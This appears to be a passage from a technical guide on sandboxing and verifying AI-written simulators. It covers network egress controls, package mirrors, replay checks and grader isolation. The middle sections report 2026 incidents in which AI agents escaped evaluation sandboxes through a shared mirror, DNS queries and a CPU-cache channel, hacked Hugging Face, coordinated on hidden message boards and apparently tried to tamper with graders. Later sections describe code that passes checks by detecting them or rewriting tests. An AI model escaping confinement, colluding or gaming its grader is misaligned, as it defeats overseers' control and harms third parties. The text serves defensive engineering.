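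Malware can also hide its most conspicuous behaviour during the waiting period. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 packages that delayed part of their attack by 48 to 96 hours. On systems that build and test software automatically, this part ran immediately, so a pipeline on such a system would have had no grace period after installing one.

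The method also depends on other people scanning or installing a new release before the waiting period ends. PyPI credits 13 user reports with speeding up its response to LiteLLM. If everyone waited a week, detection would depend mainly on researchers who scan new releases without using them. These researchers already do much of the detection, so widespread waiting would probably still help, but the times above were recorded when many users installed new releases immediately.

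### Delayed fixes and unfinished tasks

A waiting period delays repairs as well as malware. If a maintainer fixes a serious flaw today, a pipeline with a seven-day wait remains vulnerable for another week. Pinning versions can delay the repair much longer, because the pipeline keeps the flawed release until someone updates the lockfile. PyPI therefore advises combining waiting periods with a scanner for known vulnerabilities. Dependabot and Renovate, which propose updates automatically, skip the wait for security fixes by default.

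How much the delay matters depends on where the package runs. A flaw in a numerical library is rarely urgent in a sandbox that has no network or secrets and is deleted after each run, because the generated code can already do anything the sandbox permits. A flaw in a package used by the harness can be urgent, because the harness holds keys and processes output from untrusted code. Its operator should be able to approve one named version as an urgent fix without switching off the waiting period for everything else.

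Strict controls also leave some tasks unfinished. In the forum thread *Codex cloud agent unable to install pnpm dependencies*, users of Codex cloud report that installations failed because the agent was offline. One suggested moving the installation command to the set-up script, which helped but did not fix every error. In *Codex (Cloud) Secret Injection*, a user could not build Go projects with private dependencies because the agent lacked network access and the necessary secrets. Such projects need to download their private packages during set-up.

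Some packages fail to install when the installer refuses to run their code, for example because they are available only as source. The engineer can build such a package once in a separate sandbox and add the resulting wheel to the mirror. The harness can also log refused requests so the engineer knows which packages to review next. Until a package is approved, the generator may write an untested replacement, so a slow review can replace a small risk of malware with a larger risk of wrong physics.

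## Limiting network access and shared services

Egress control restricts the network traffic that leaves the sandbox. It is meant to stop a malicious package from sending out a stolen key and a generated program from searching outside for an answer it can't find inside. This is hard because many pipelines leave a few internal services reachable, and those services have their own network connections.

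### Controlling outgoing traffic

The simplest control is to give the sandbox no network access. The harness writes the input to a file, starts the run and reads the output from another file. The falling-block simulator doesn't need a connection, even for packages, because the harness can install them before the run.

Some generators need to fetch packages or documentation while they work. An allowlisting proxy, a program that makes connections on behalf of the sandbox, can handle their requests in four steps.

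1. A firewall drops all traffic from the sandbox except traffic to the proxy.
2. The generated program tells the proxy which site it needs.
3. The proxy compares the site's name with its allowlist. If it finds the name, it looks up the address and refuses any address inside the operator's own network.
4. The proxy opens the connection, passes data in both directions and logs the request.

Websites usually encrypt their traffic, so the proxy can read the name of the site but not the page or the data. Allowing a site therefore allows every page and account on it, including accounts where generated code could upload a stolen key. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can restrict requests to downloads, but even a download request can carry a message in its URL.

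Domain name lookups need their own filter because a program can use them to exchange data with an outside server even if a firewall blocks every connection to it. To find a site's numerical address through the domain name system (DNS), a program sends the site's name to a server called a resolver. If the resolver does not have the address, it forwards the query, which eventually reaches a server that the domain's owner controls. The query carries any text the program put into the name, and the answer can carry text back. A filtering resolver answers only queries about listed domains, and only for the record types the task needs. If a proxy looks up all the names, the sandbox needs no resolver.

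A second firewall outside the sandbox should enforce the same limits. Code that gains root in a virtual machine can rewrite the firewall rules there, but not those on a separate gateway. The two firewalls should also have separate administrator accounts, so that an attacker who obtains one account can't use it to open both.

| Control | How it stops a simulator from sending out a key | What could still let the key out |
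|---|---|---|
| No network | The simulator has no connection to use | Output that the harness passes on; a flaw in the sandbox |
| Allowlisting proxy | The proxy refuses unlisted sites | A listed site that accepts uploads from anyone |
| DNS filtering | The resolver refuses names outside the listed domains | A listed domain that an attacker controls |
| Outer firewall | The gateway drops forbidden traffic even if the code controls the sandbox | A permitted service with its own connections |

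### What an allowed service can reach

Suppose the sandbox may contact only a package mirror. Many mirrors download a package from a public registry the first time somebody requests it, so they need internet access. Sandboxed code that takes over such a mirror can use that access. The firewall's rules permit traffic from the sandbox to the mirror and from the mirror to the internet.

The code may be able to misuse the mirror without taking it over, through server-side request forgery, a class of flaw that lets a user make a server send requests to an address the user chooses. Mirrors are exposed to this because they fetch files from other servers. The memory check in GCOS III had a similar gap.

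If every run logs in to the mirror with the same password, the mirror cannot tell the runs apart, so the operator cannot reduce one run's permissions or block it without doing the same to the others. If the shared account can write files, runs can also use those files to pass messages to each other.

### The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing used a package mirror to reach the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report in August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the same events for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They spent six days at OpenAI and read mainly records from 7 to 13 July. Their investigation largely excluded earlier events and OpenAI's response, so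 information about those comes mostly from OpenAI itself. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they state that any removal important to their conclusions is noted in the text.

Each agent worked in its own container, with tools such as a shell and Python. The tests involved in the break-in had no direct internet access, but their containers could install packages from an internal mirror that ran JFrog's Artifactory software. Many containers logged in to the mirror with the same credential. Some other workloads could also use a web cache, which fetched pages under central controls.

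The first signs came during training. On 8 May, an agent received a spreadsheet task with links to files on Google Drive, which it could not open. It tried request forgery against the mirror and failed, but the attempt left a file there. On 12 May, an agent that lacked a protein database file left a note on the mirror asking other agents for it. Other agents began finding such notes the next day and added their own. They could use the mirror as a message board without exploiting a software flaw, because the shared credential allowed them to write files as well as download them.

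By 26 May, agents had succeeded with request forgery and reached the internet through the mirror. An internal team noticed messages and forbidden internet access around then. Also on 26 May, agents in an unrelated workload used the web cache to reach Hugging Face, where they logged in with credentials that users had accidentally made public. They set up a small relay program on the site and sent a Google search through it. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this episode to the July break-in, but it shows that if a proxy permits a site that runs its users' programs, agents can use that site to reach others.

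On 26 June, agents became administrators of the mirror by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in how it verified credentials when renewing them. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about a scan for open ports on the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and saw that its agents were using the mirror to exchange messages and reach other systems. The staff on call still advised that there was no need to stop the run.

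The agents used the mirror so heavily that it went down late on 4 July. Responders took it offline the next day after discovering that agents had gained administrator access. They rebuilt the mirror, removed the shared credential from new runs and blocked the vulnerable functions. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. Agents were on the internet again just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt mirror came online.

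The agents also started a new message board, this time by writing messages in the names of directories on the mirror. According to Wijk and colleagues, this needed only the permissions for installing packages. The mirror did not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could see what others were downloading even before exchanging any messages.

On 9 July, two agents independently gained root access on the virtual machine around their sandbox. The second tried to connect directly to the internet from there, but OpenAI's outbound controls blocked it, as intended. The agent then got out indirectly by exploiting the mirror.

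Over the next few days, agents collected more exposed Hugging Face credentials and found flaws in how the company's servers processed datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran code on 41 production workers, gained root access to at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues count roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents that joined the attack. OpenAI describes the agents as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the grader worked, as part of a wider effort to deceive or tamper with it.

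Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, without knowing that OpenAI's agents were responsible. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July, about unusual activity by accounts connected to the mirror. That day, agents used the public kernel flaw described earlier to gain root on one of OpenAI's machines. In a separate run, agents based on another model found key material that earlier agents had left in the mirror's cache, and used it to make themselves administrators again. Starting each run in a fresh container could not prevent this, because the mirror kept files between runs. On 20 July, OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the break-in, informed Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym entirely.

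### Tasks that nobody had solved

Impossible or very difficult tasks caused much of the probing. According to OpenAI, 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) had never been solved by any model. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task.

The figures don't prove that all 198 tasks are impossible, and difficulty was not the only influence. OpenAI let some agents work much longer than its products allow, and participation in the message board could rise with the amount of reasoning. Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to change the time on a social-media post, but its interface had no way to do so. It found that its browser ran with root privileges, used them to change the time, and earned a reward. OpenAI found that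 such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the attack.

The same pressure can arise in a simulator pipeline by accident. Suppose the harness requires a program that reproduces a recorded fall of 5 m in 2.48 s, with g fixed at 9.81 m/s² and no air resistance. If someone mislabeled a recording from the Moon as one from Earth, no correct simulator can match it. A program can pass only by copying the recorded time, breaking the rule about g, or interfering with the grader. Missing mesh files and unavailable packages can also make a task impossible.

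An engineer can reduce this pressure by checking that each task has at least one known solution and that the sandbox contains every file it needs. The generator should also be able to report that it cannot finish a task and why, and the harness should set such tasks aside for a person to inspect. If the search scores an honest report the same as a crash, the generator has no incentive to report.

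The July agents were also unusual because they were working on hacking tasks with reduced safeguards, and the main model had been trained to be persistent. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, the harness and instructions from its Codex product reduced attacks on infrastructure to less than 1% of the earlier rate. But the May agents were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a protein file, so a generator with an ordinary simulation task could plausibly start probing in the same way.

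### Repairs and the September incident

OpenAI responded on 20 July by requiring every workload in that research environment to run in a microVM and, at first, denying all outbound traffic. It cut off access to the mirror and later removed the mirror from the environment. The new design has separate network controls at the sandbox and around the whole cluster of machines. High-risk code may not reach the internet directly or through another service, but it may use a cache for certain tasks. Further controls are meant to stop a workload or a compromised service from changing its own network limits.

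These measures caused significant costs and delays to research, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI also removed other potentially vulnerable shared services and reduced standing privileges, which are permissions an account holds even when it isn't using them. Expanded monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computation needed to run the models it covered.

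A further gap appeared on 20 September, when an agent in training had to identify the author of a blog post using only stored web pages. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* (2026), the search tool gave no useful results, so the agent first tried and failed to contact search engines directly. It then discovered that its DNS resolver forwarded queries to the outside, and used this to query a public chatbot. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, notes that this was the first such escape OpenAI had reported since announcing its improved controls in August.

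*OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had prepared a safety case, an argument for why the run was safe. It assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any successful attempt. The model did reach the internet. Monitoring detected the connection within about 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But the run did not stop automatically as planned, and staff cancelled it only after about two and a half hours.

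Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that a review then found more cases in which agents had reached outside services through DNS, which monitoring had not always rated as severe. OpenAI also found that people or systems had misread some alerts. They took an agent's failure to get the information it was seeking as a sign that the attempt had failed, even though requests had left the sandbox. This test can miss data leaks, because a DNS query can carry a secret out even if no answer returns.

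OpenAI added blocks at two independent layers, either of which should prevent the same escape, and limited DNS to approved domains and record types. It also paused training of its most capable models until 1 October. To address the slow shutdown, it later built a control that stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a command, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* on the Chinese technology site IT之家.

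### Training on a stored copy of the web

In October, OpenAI announced that its most advanced models would train without live internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* explains that their agents still use browsers and search tools, but on stored web pages. The environment keeps some connections to outside networks, which OpenAI needs to operate and monitor the experiments.

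OpenAI red-teamed this arrangement by having its own agents attack isolated copies of its infrastructure, and it gave them code and configuration details. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* presents the results. The services that remained reachable handled metrics, logging and authentication. None was meant for browsing the web, but the agents found flaws in almost all of them that gave "limited forms of internet access", as quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

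OpenAI says in ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) that the agents found no route to the internet that they could easily exploit while hiding from the monitors. Routes that are difficult to exploit or hard to hide from the monitors may still exist. OpenAI says it used the findings to strengthen its defences, but Diario TI notes that outside evaluators have not verified all the repairs.

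The tests also produced a modern case of Lampson's confinement problem. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI goes offline; agents still talk via CPU cache*, citing The Verge, describes agents on separate virtual machines that exchanged secrets without a network or a shared file. One agent changed what the processor kept in its cache, and the other measured how long data took to load. Two simulators on the same processor could in principle do the same, so runs that must not exchange secrets should use separate physical machines.

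### Other unauthorised access in 2026

Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, disclosed that models had accessed real organisations during evaluations, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. eWeek regards these cases as evidence of an industry-wide risk.

Another OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian health-services portal on 18 June while looking for information about public spending on medicines. OpenAI discovered this only on 11 August. Mediafax reports that Australian authorities found no access to individuals' personal data. Kahn writes that the research organisation Transluce found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September, but OpenAI had not responded to questions about it.

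In some incidents OpenAI has disclosed, including the one at Hugging Face, agents used credentials that people had left exposed on the internet. Removing secrets from the sandbox does not prevent this if code inside it can search the web.

### A badly built sandbox or a limit of sandboxing

Poor design can explain much of the July incident. OpenAI gave many agents the same credential, let that credential write to a shared server and connected the server to the internet. The kernel flaw that agents exploited on 19 July was already public. There had also been warnings for two months. The August report shows that agents had been misusing the mirror since the spring and that staff had let a suspicious run continue. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims responsibility for the Hugging Face hack*, written after the first disclosure in July, instead describes an unknown flaw in a package proxy.

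Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with how OpenAI's nonprofit parent oversees the company, focuses on how OpenAI supervised an unreleased model, how it reacted when agents coordinated an escape, and how quickly it resumed testing after a partial repair. OpenAI concedes that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

OpenAI's technical report nevertheless concludes that nobody should assume any single control is fully robust, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) warns against relying on sandboxing alone for highly capable models. The strongest evidence for this is that failures continued after repairs. Agents got through the rebuilt mirror within two days, even though OpenAI had removed the shared credential and closed the known flaws. The September escape came after a much larger overhaul, and the October tests found escapes from hardened virtual machines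 and flaws in nearly every remaining service.

Companies that supply sandboxes benefit commercially if customers believe a better one would have prevented the incident. Nvidia, for example, released an open-source platform for sandboxing agents in late September, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. OpenAI benefits if the incident looks like an industry-wide problem, and its technical report recommends a review feature in Codex that the company says would have flagged most of the dangerous actions.

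Design mistakes explain the July escape better than any general limit of sandboxing does. Without an outbound connection, the mirror could not have become a route to the internet through request forgery, whatever its other flaws. But the later findings came from environments where OpenAI had already corrected the most obvious mistakes. A better-built sandbox would probably have prevented the July escape but still have needed supervision.

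Monitoring also has limits. OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The developers already knew what had happened in July, so the replay is weak evidence that the system would catch unfamiliar attacks. An early alert also helps only if somebody stops the run, and the staff on call did not do so on 27 June.

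### A network plan for a simulator

Most simulators can run without a network. If a task needs a service, the engineer should assume that generated code may take over that service, and should remove every connection the service doesn't need.

| Service | Connections it often has | Safer arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Package mirror | Public registries | A read-only copy without internet access, which a separate job fills with approved packages |
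| DNS resolver | Name servers across the internet | No resolver; a short fixed list of internal addresses |
| Web cache | Live websites | Stored pages only |
| Logging and metrics | Monitoring systems, sometimes at another company | The harness reads the simulator's output and sends the logs itself |
| Authentication | Accounts and credential stores | One temporary credential per run, valid for one service |

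The separate job that fills the package mirror needs internet access, but it should not accept requests from sandboxes. If it copied any package a sandbox named, generated code could still send a message to the internet by encoding it in the package name. An engineer should review each package before adding it to the job's list.

A mirror that serves several runs should also hide each run's requests from the others and store nothing the runs send. For the tumbling block, the harness could start a small mirror containing only MuJoCo and its dependencies, then delete it when the run ends. This uses more storage than one permanent mirror but removes the kind of shared space where OpenAI's agents exchanged notes and left keys.

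The harness also needs a firewall that lets it contact only the generator and the few services it uses, and that blocks the sandbox from routing traffic through the harness. If the simulator of the falling block returns a web address instead of a landing time, the harness should reject the value without opening the address.

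## Checking a simulator that the model wrote or altered

If the model wrote the simulator or could edit it, the harness has to test the simulator's physics before anyone relies on its results, no matter how well the sandbox isolates the code.

### Halved gravity

Suppose the generator halves g to 4.905 m/s². The block then takes √(10/4.905), or about 1.43 s, to fall 5 m and lands at about 7.0 m/s. Neither number looks absurd, since a real block takes 1.43 s to fall from 10 m.

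Programmers often test physics code by checking that it conserves energy. As the block comes down a height h and reaches speed v, each kilogram loses gh of potential energy and gains ½v² of kinetic energy. Without air resistance, the two amounts should match. If the simulator uses the wrong value of g, this test can catch the error only if it gets g from another source.

| Source of g | Energy lost, gh | Energy gained, ½v² | Result |
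|---|---|---|---|
| The simulator (4.905) | 24.5 J | 24.5 J | Pass |
| A value held outside it (9.81) | 49.1 J | 24.5 J | Fail |

The block conserves energy under the simulator's own constants, so a check that reads g from the simulator would pass with any value, including the Moon's. The check needs its own g = 9.81 m/s², stored where the generator cannot write. Programmers are normally right to define each constant in only one place, and MuJoCo's gravity setting is easy to read from a program, so someone writing a harness could easily make the mistake of taking g from the simulator.

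### Five checks before acceptance

The harness can test a generated or edited simulator in five steps, all of them outside the simulator's process.

1. Required interface: the simulator must provide certain functions with fixed arguments, so that the harness can request any single step as well as a final answer.
2. Deterministic seeds: the same state, action and random seed must always produce the same next state.
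3. Declared invariants: conditions such as the energy balance must hold throughout a set of test runs.
4. Replay checks: the harness feeds the simulator recorded states and actions that the generator has never seen, and compares the output with the recording.
5. Reference simulator: the harness runs a trusted simulator on inputs of its own choosing and compares the two.

For board and card games, *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) lists functions that apply a move, return the legal moves, identify the player to move, and return the rewards and each player's view. The falling-block simulator needs only two functions, to create a block at a given height and to advance it by one step. A program that returns every state unchanged would satisfy this interface, so checking the interface only makes the later checks possible.

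Seeds matter because the harness must distinguish errors from chance variation. Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, make every function deterministic and treat dice rolls and card deals as moves by an extra player called "chance". Schwoebel and colleagues store the seed in the state instead. They tested this on a queue with a 0.3 probability of a new arrival. The arrival rate in the accepted programs was within 1.2 percentage points of that probability over 2,000 steps, and replays gave identical results. The harness should choose the seed, because a generator that chooses its own could try many and keep one that gives a favorable result.

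Checking an invariant requires a tolerance, because simulators work in steps, which can introduce errors. A simulator that moves the block before updating its speed adds ½g²Δt² of energy per kilogram in each step of length Δt. Over the whole fall, the gain is about 0.2% with steps of 0.002 s and about 11% with steps of 0.1 s. A tolerance of 1% therefore accepts the fine steps and rejects the coarse ones, which the model may have chosen by mistake. But the check also passes a simulator in which the block hangs motionless in the air, because the block's energy stays constant.

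The table compares three faulty simulators, assuming that all recorded falls start below 10 m. One uses half the correct gravity. Another has memorised the recorded falls it was shown and leaves the block where it is in any other state. The third starts the block at exactly 100 m whenever it should be dropped from higher.

| Check | Halved gravity | Memorised falls | 100 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
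| Interface and seeds | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Energy, g from the simulator | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Energy, g held outside | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Replay of falls the generator saw | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Replay of withheld falls | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Reference simulator, heights up to 400 m | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The reference can be the formula t = √(2h/g) for the falling block, or MuJoCo started from a clean image for a tumbling block. If the generator edited an existing simulator, the unedited version is a good reference wherever the edit should make no difference. For example, if the edit makes gravity weaken with height, a fall from 5 m must still take 1.01 s, while the block's initial acceleration at 400 km should be about 8.7 m/s². Tiny numerical differences grow quickly when objects bounce and tumble, so the harness should compare single steps or short runs instead of final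 positions.

When there is no reference to check a simulator against, it can be compared with other versions of the same simulator. Schwoebel and colleagues had language models write a simulator several times and compared each program's output with the majority's. On 900 combinations of program and test case, disagreement with the majority identified every error and raised no false alarms. This works only if most of the programs are right. If the written rules are ambiguous and every model misreads them in the same way, the majority is wrong.

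### How many replay checks are enough

Suppose a simulator is wrong on a fraction p of transitions. A randomly chosen check misses the fault with probability 1 − p, so the simulator passes n independent checks with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To bring this below 5%, n must exceed ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is roughly 3/p when p is small.

| Wrong transitions | Chance of passing 60 checks | Checks needed to get below 5% |
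|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.6% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

A simulator with halved gravity is wrong at every step, so one check exposes the fault if the tolerance is tight enough. In 0.002 s, the block's speed should rise by 0.0196 m/s, but the altered simulator adds only 0.0098 m/s. The large numbers in the table apply to faults that appear only in unusual states.

The formula requires independent checks. A single fall contains about 500 steps, but they all have the same starting height and much the same conditions, so they count as far fewer than 500 independent checks. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) makes the related point that n does not increase when the harness tests each repaired version of a simulator on the same recordings.

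Automated search weakens the guarantee further. If a search produces 1,000 programs that are each wrong on 5% of transitions, about 46 will pass 60 checks. The harness would need 194 checks to have less than a 5% chance of passing any of them. It should also keep two sets of recordings, one for sending failures back to the generator and one for the final decision, because a case is no longer withheld once the generator has seen it.

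The checks also assume that the simulator cannot distinguish them from ordinary use. A program that uses the correct g for its first 60 calls and half of it afterwards will pass 60 checks made at the start, whatever the formula predicts. The harness can make checks harder to detect by using the same functions, process settings and range of inputs as in ordinary use, and by denying the program access to clocks and files that might reveal the difference. It can also record the transitions that the simulator computes during real work and later recompute a random sample with the reference. The simulator cannot change its answers in response to this check because they have already been recorded.

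Random checks can also leave parts of a program untested. Schwoebel and colleagues used 10,000 examples to train a simple memoriser, which looks up the most similar recorded transition. It reproduced all eight test runs exactly but got only 30% of cases right in a set designed to reach every branch of the rules. In another experiment, they had to identify the true rules of a small world among 108 candidates. This took 11.2 transitions on average with actions chosen to separate the remaining candidates, compared with 14.7 with random actions, which never identified the rules in two of the five cases. An engineer should therefore add hand-picked cases, such as a drop from zero height, but count only the random checks towards n.

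### Whether verification improved results

Lehrach and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules of ten games and five recorded games of each. Their harness turned every recorded transition into tests of the next state, the rewards, the players' views and the legal moves. As in WorldCoder, the harness returned failures to the model for repair until the program passed every test or the budget for model calls ran out. They then measured the program's accuracy on 10,000 withheld transitions from 100 other games, in which each player either moved at random or used a planner that had access to the true rules.

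The programs for the five games without hidden information were highly accurate on the withheld transitions. The other five games were harder.

| Game | Accuracy on recorded games | Accuracy on withheld games |
|---|---|---|
| Quadranto | 100% | 100% |
| Leduc poker | 100% | 99.8% |
| Bargaining | 100% | 98.3% |
| Hand of war | 100% | 98.1% |
| Gin rummy | 78% | 75% |

For gin rummy, the paper's text gives slightly higher figures, 84% and 79%. The programs for Leduc poker, Bargaining and Hand of war passed every test on the recorded games but still contained errors. In Leduc poker, about 0.2% of withheld transitions were wrong, so it would take roughly 1,300 independent checks to have a 95% chance of finding an error.

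Withheld tests mattered even more when the recordings left out the hidden information. The harness could then check only whether a program's guesses about that information reproduced what the player had seen. In Bargaining, the guesses passed all of these tests on the recorded games but only 67% on withheld ones.

Repeated testing helped the generator. Hand of war took an average of 144 model calls, so the first drafts were evidently far from passing. In the five games without hidden information, a planner using the generated program played about as well as one using the true rules. However, Lehrach and colleagues had true versions of all ten games to compare with, and an engineer with a new problem may not have a true version.

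OpenWorld, the framework by Schwoebel and colleagues, relies mainly on invariants. They report that its checks raised accuracy on test cases by 0.24, on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with accepting programs without checking them. In a small comparison with a weak generator, the checks alone accepted 62% of programs, with an average accuracy of 0.62. When the generator could repair rejected programs, the framework accepted all of them, but the accuracy of accepted programs rose only to 0.65.

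Results also depend on how complicated the world is. With a seven-billion-parameter generator, accuracy fell from 1.00 for worlds with four interacting rules to 0.53 for eight and 0.15 for sixteen. Success at simulating a falling block is therefore poor evidence that the same generator can simulate a robot hand.

Rodionov's ARC-AGI-3 experiment comes closer to measuring what verification adds. The supplied checker replayed every recorded attempt in the agent's simulator, which had to match every cell of each 64 × 64 picture. The agent could override visual details that it did not yet understand, but the checker reported each override as a warning. A separate program tested whether the agent's planner could still solve the completed levels inside the simulator.

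The table compares this variant with the most similar one, which also had to write and simplify a simulator but received no checker. The score measures completed levels and efficiency relative to first-time human players.

| Model and reasoning effort | Score without checker | Score with checker | Additional token cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 30.6 | 39.2 | 16% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 53.1 | 53.7 | 16% |
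| GPT-5.5, high | 58.4 | 65.6 | 49% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 73.1 | 74.8 | 36% |

Two of the differences are too small to mean much, because each agent played each game only once per setting and scores for a single game varied widely. On one game, the variant with the checker scored 4.8 in one setting and between 48 and 100 in the other three. The larger gains are more convincing, though the supplied templates may also have contributed to them.

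With the newer GPT-5.6 Sol at extra-high effort, agents with the checker scored 99.0, and agents that only had to describe the game in words scored 92.3. The checker variant cost 2.8 times as much. At the highest effort, the gap narrowed to 2.8 points, perhaps because both scores were close to the maximum. Checking seems to help agents build better simulators, but a strong agent can often manage without it. An engineer who has to trust the simulator's output needs the checks even if they do not raise the agent's score.

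### How planners exploit honest errors

A simulator can pass its replay checks and still fail when a planner uses it. Suppose a shelf 0.2 m thick lies below a block, and a planner must choose a drop height that gets the block to the floor. A real block dropped from any height would stop on the shelf, provided the shelf holds. The simulator takes steps of 0.01 s and tests for contact only at the end of each step.

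After falling more than 20 m, the block is moving faster than 20 m/s and covers more than 0.2 m per step. It can then be above the shelf at the end of one step and below it at the end of the next, in which case the simulator doesn't register a collision. Recorded falls from below 10 m would all match the simulator's results, but a planner that tries heights up to 100 m will soon find a height that appears to work and return it as the solution.

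The planner has no information about the bug and does not change any code. It compares many plans and keeps the one with the highest predicted score, so it favours plans whose scores the simulator overestimates. A fault that affects only one in a thousand random plans can determine which plan the planner keeps if its search reaches an affected plan. The relevant value of p is therefore the error rate on the states the planner visits, which may be much higher than the rate on random recordings.

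A related problem is that planners reach positions that random play seldom does. Aguilar Martín measured this in a small chess variant where the side with more pieces wins if neither side has won after 100 moves, counting both players' moves. This rule decided only 2.5% of random games but about half of the games between planners. A check of 40 random games has a 36% chance, (1 − 0.0253)⁴⁰, of including none decided by the rule.

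GPT-5.4-mini wrote the simulator 20 times from a description that omitted one of the game's rules. Nine of the programs got a perfect score on the replay check, all in runs where the missing rule had not decided any recorded game. Planners using these nine programs won 34.5% of their games against a planner with the true rules, while two planners with the true rules split their games almost evenly. Other mistakes in the programs may explain some of this loss. But a hand-written simulator that lacked only this rule still lowered the win rate from 49.5% to 40.4%, even though an almost identical generated program was right on at least 98% of the states its planner visited.

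The models still failed to work out the rule after seeing 54 real transitions that depended on it, but they wrote it correctly at once when the description included it. An engineer who finds this kind of error should correct the written specification before adding more recordings.

It also helps to check the simulator on the planner's own playthroughs. In another game, which Aguilar Martín built to expose the problem, 2,000 random playthroughs revealed no mismatch in a faulty simulator. Replacing one of them with a playthrough by a trusted planner revealed four mismatches, enough to reject the simulator.

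Physical simulators have similar problems. *VisualPatchWorld* (Bai, 2026) describes a system that infers simulators from recorded movements and uses them to control simulated robots. On an object-pushing task, a planner using the generated simulator succeeded 22% of the time. With the true physics engine, planners succeeded at least 90% of the time on every task. Most of the gap closed when the generated simulator scored all the plans and the true engine rescored the best 30%. The good plans were evidently in that 30%, but the generated simulator had ranked worse ones above them. Rescoring only the best plans suits pipelines in which the reference simulator is too slow to test every plan.

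If the planner acts in a real environment, the harness can also compare the simulator's prediction with the real result after every action. Rodionov supplied a program that predicts the next observation, carries out one action and abandons the plan if the prediction was wrong. The instructions did not mention this program, so his results do not show how much it would help. In the shelf example, it would stop the plan as soon as the real block landed on the shelf, but the block would already have been dropped.

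Planning with a bad model can be worse than acting without one. Schwoebel and colleagues tested a planner that looked two steps ahead, using a language model to predict each next state. It scored 0.0, while random actions scored 3.8, simple rules without a model scored 5.0, and planning with a verified program scored 7.5. Some of the language model's replies were unreadable and were counted as predicting "no change", so wrong predictions may explain only part of the failure.

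Deliberate alteration requires a different response from an accidental error. The simulator that misses the shelf has the same bug whether the harness is checking it or a planner is using it, so checks on the planner's states will find the bug at the rate the formula predicts, and the harness can send the failed case to the generator for repair. But a generator or malicious package that alters gravity to pass a test can make the change depend on height, the number of calls or any other sign of a check. Passing more checks of the same kind is then weak evidence that the simulator is correct, and a repair request may only teach the generator which cases to get right.

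The output alone often does not show whether an error in the simulator is a mistake or an exploit, because a wrong value for gravitational acceleration can be a typing error. An engineer can look at the source code and the conditions under which the error appears. If the physics changes only in states that the checks do not cover, or only after a certain number of calls, the harness should discard the program and the engineer should find out what rewarded the change. A common cause is a grader that generated code can read or change.

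## Keeping the grader out of the model's reach

Many pipelines run the grader in the sandbox where the generator worked, because the files and software the grader needs are already there. Generated code can then raise its score without improving the simulator, even if the sandbox has no flaws.

### How a shared sandbox corrupts a score

Suppose a test file drops the simulated block from several heights and checks that each landing time matches the expected one to within 0.01 s. A test runner, which finds and runs such tests, prints a report. The harness reads it and checks that the run finished within a second. If all of this happens in one container, generated code that should fail can pass in at least five ways.

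| What the code can reach | What it can do |
|---|---|
| Tests | Change the expected 1.01 s to the Moon's 2.48 s, or widen the accepted error |
| Configuration files that the test runner loads automatically | Make the runner skip tests or record failures as passes |
| Clock | Replace the function that reads the time, so that a slow simulation seems fast |
| Report | Print a list of passed tests and end the process before any test runs |
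| Reference answers | Read the expected times and return them |

Read-only test files prevent changes to the tests but leave the other four routes open. Automatically loaded configuration is easy to overlook because it doesn't appear in the tests. Protecting the clock matters most when a search rewards faster simulators. Python code can replace a timing function as easily as it can replace a MuJoCo function, so the harness has to time the whole process from outside.

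### The flaw in SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a widely cited benchmark for coding agents. It gives an agent a problem report from a real GitHub project, and the agent submits a patch (a set of changes to the project's files). Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, found a serious flaw in how it grades these patches.

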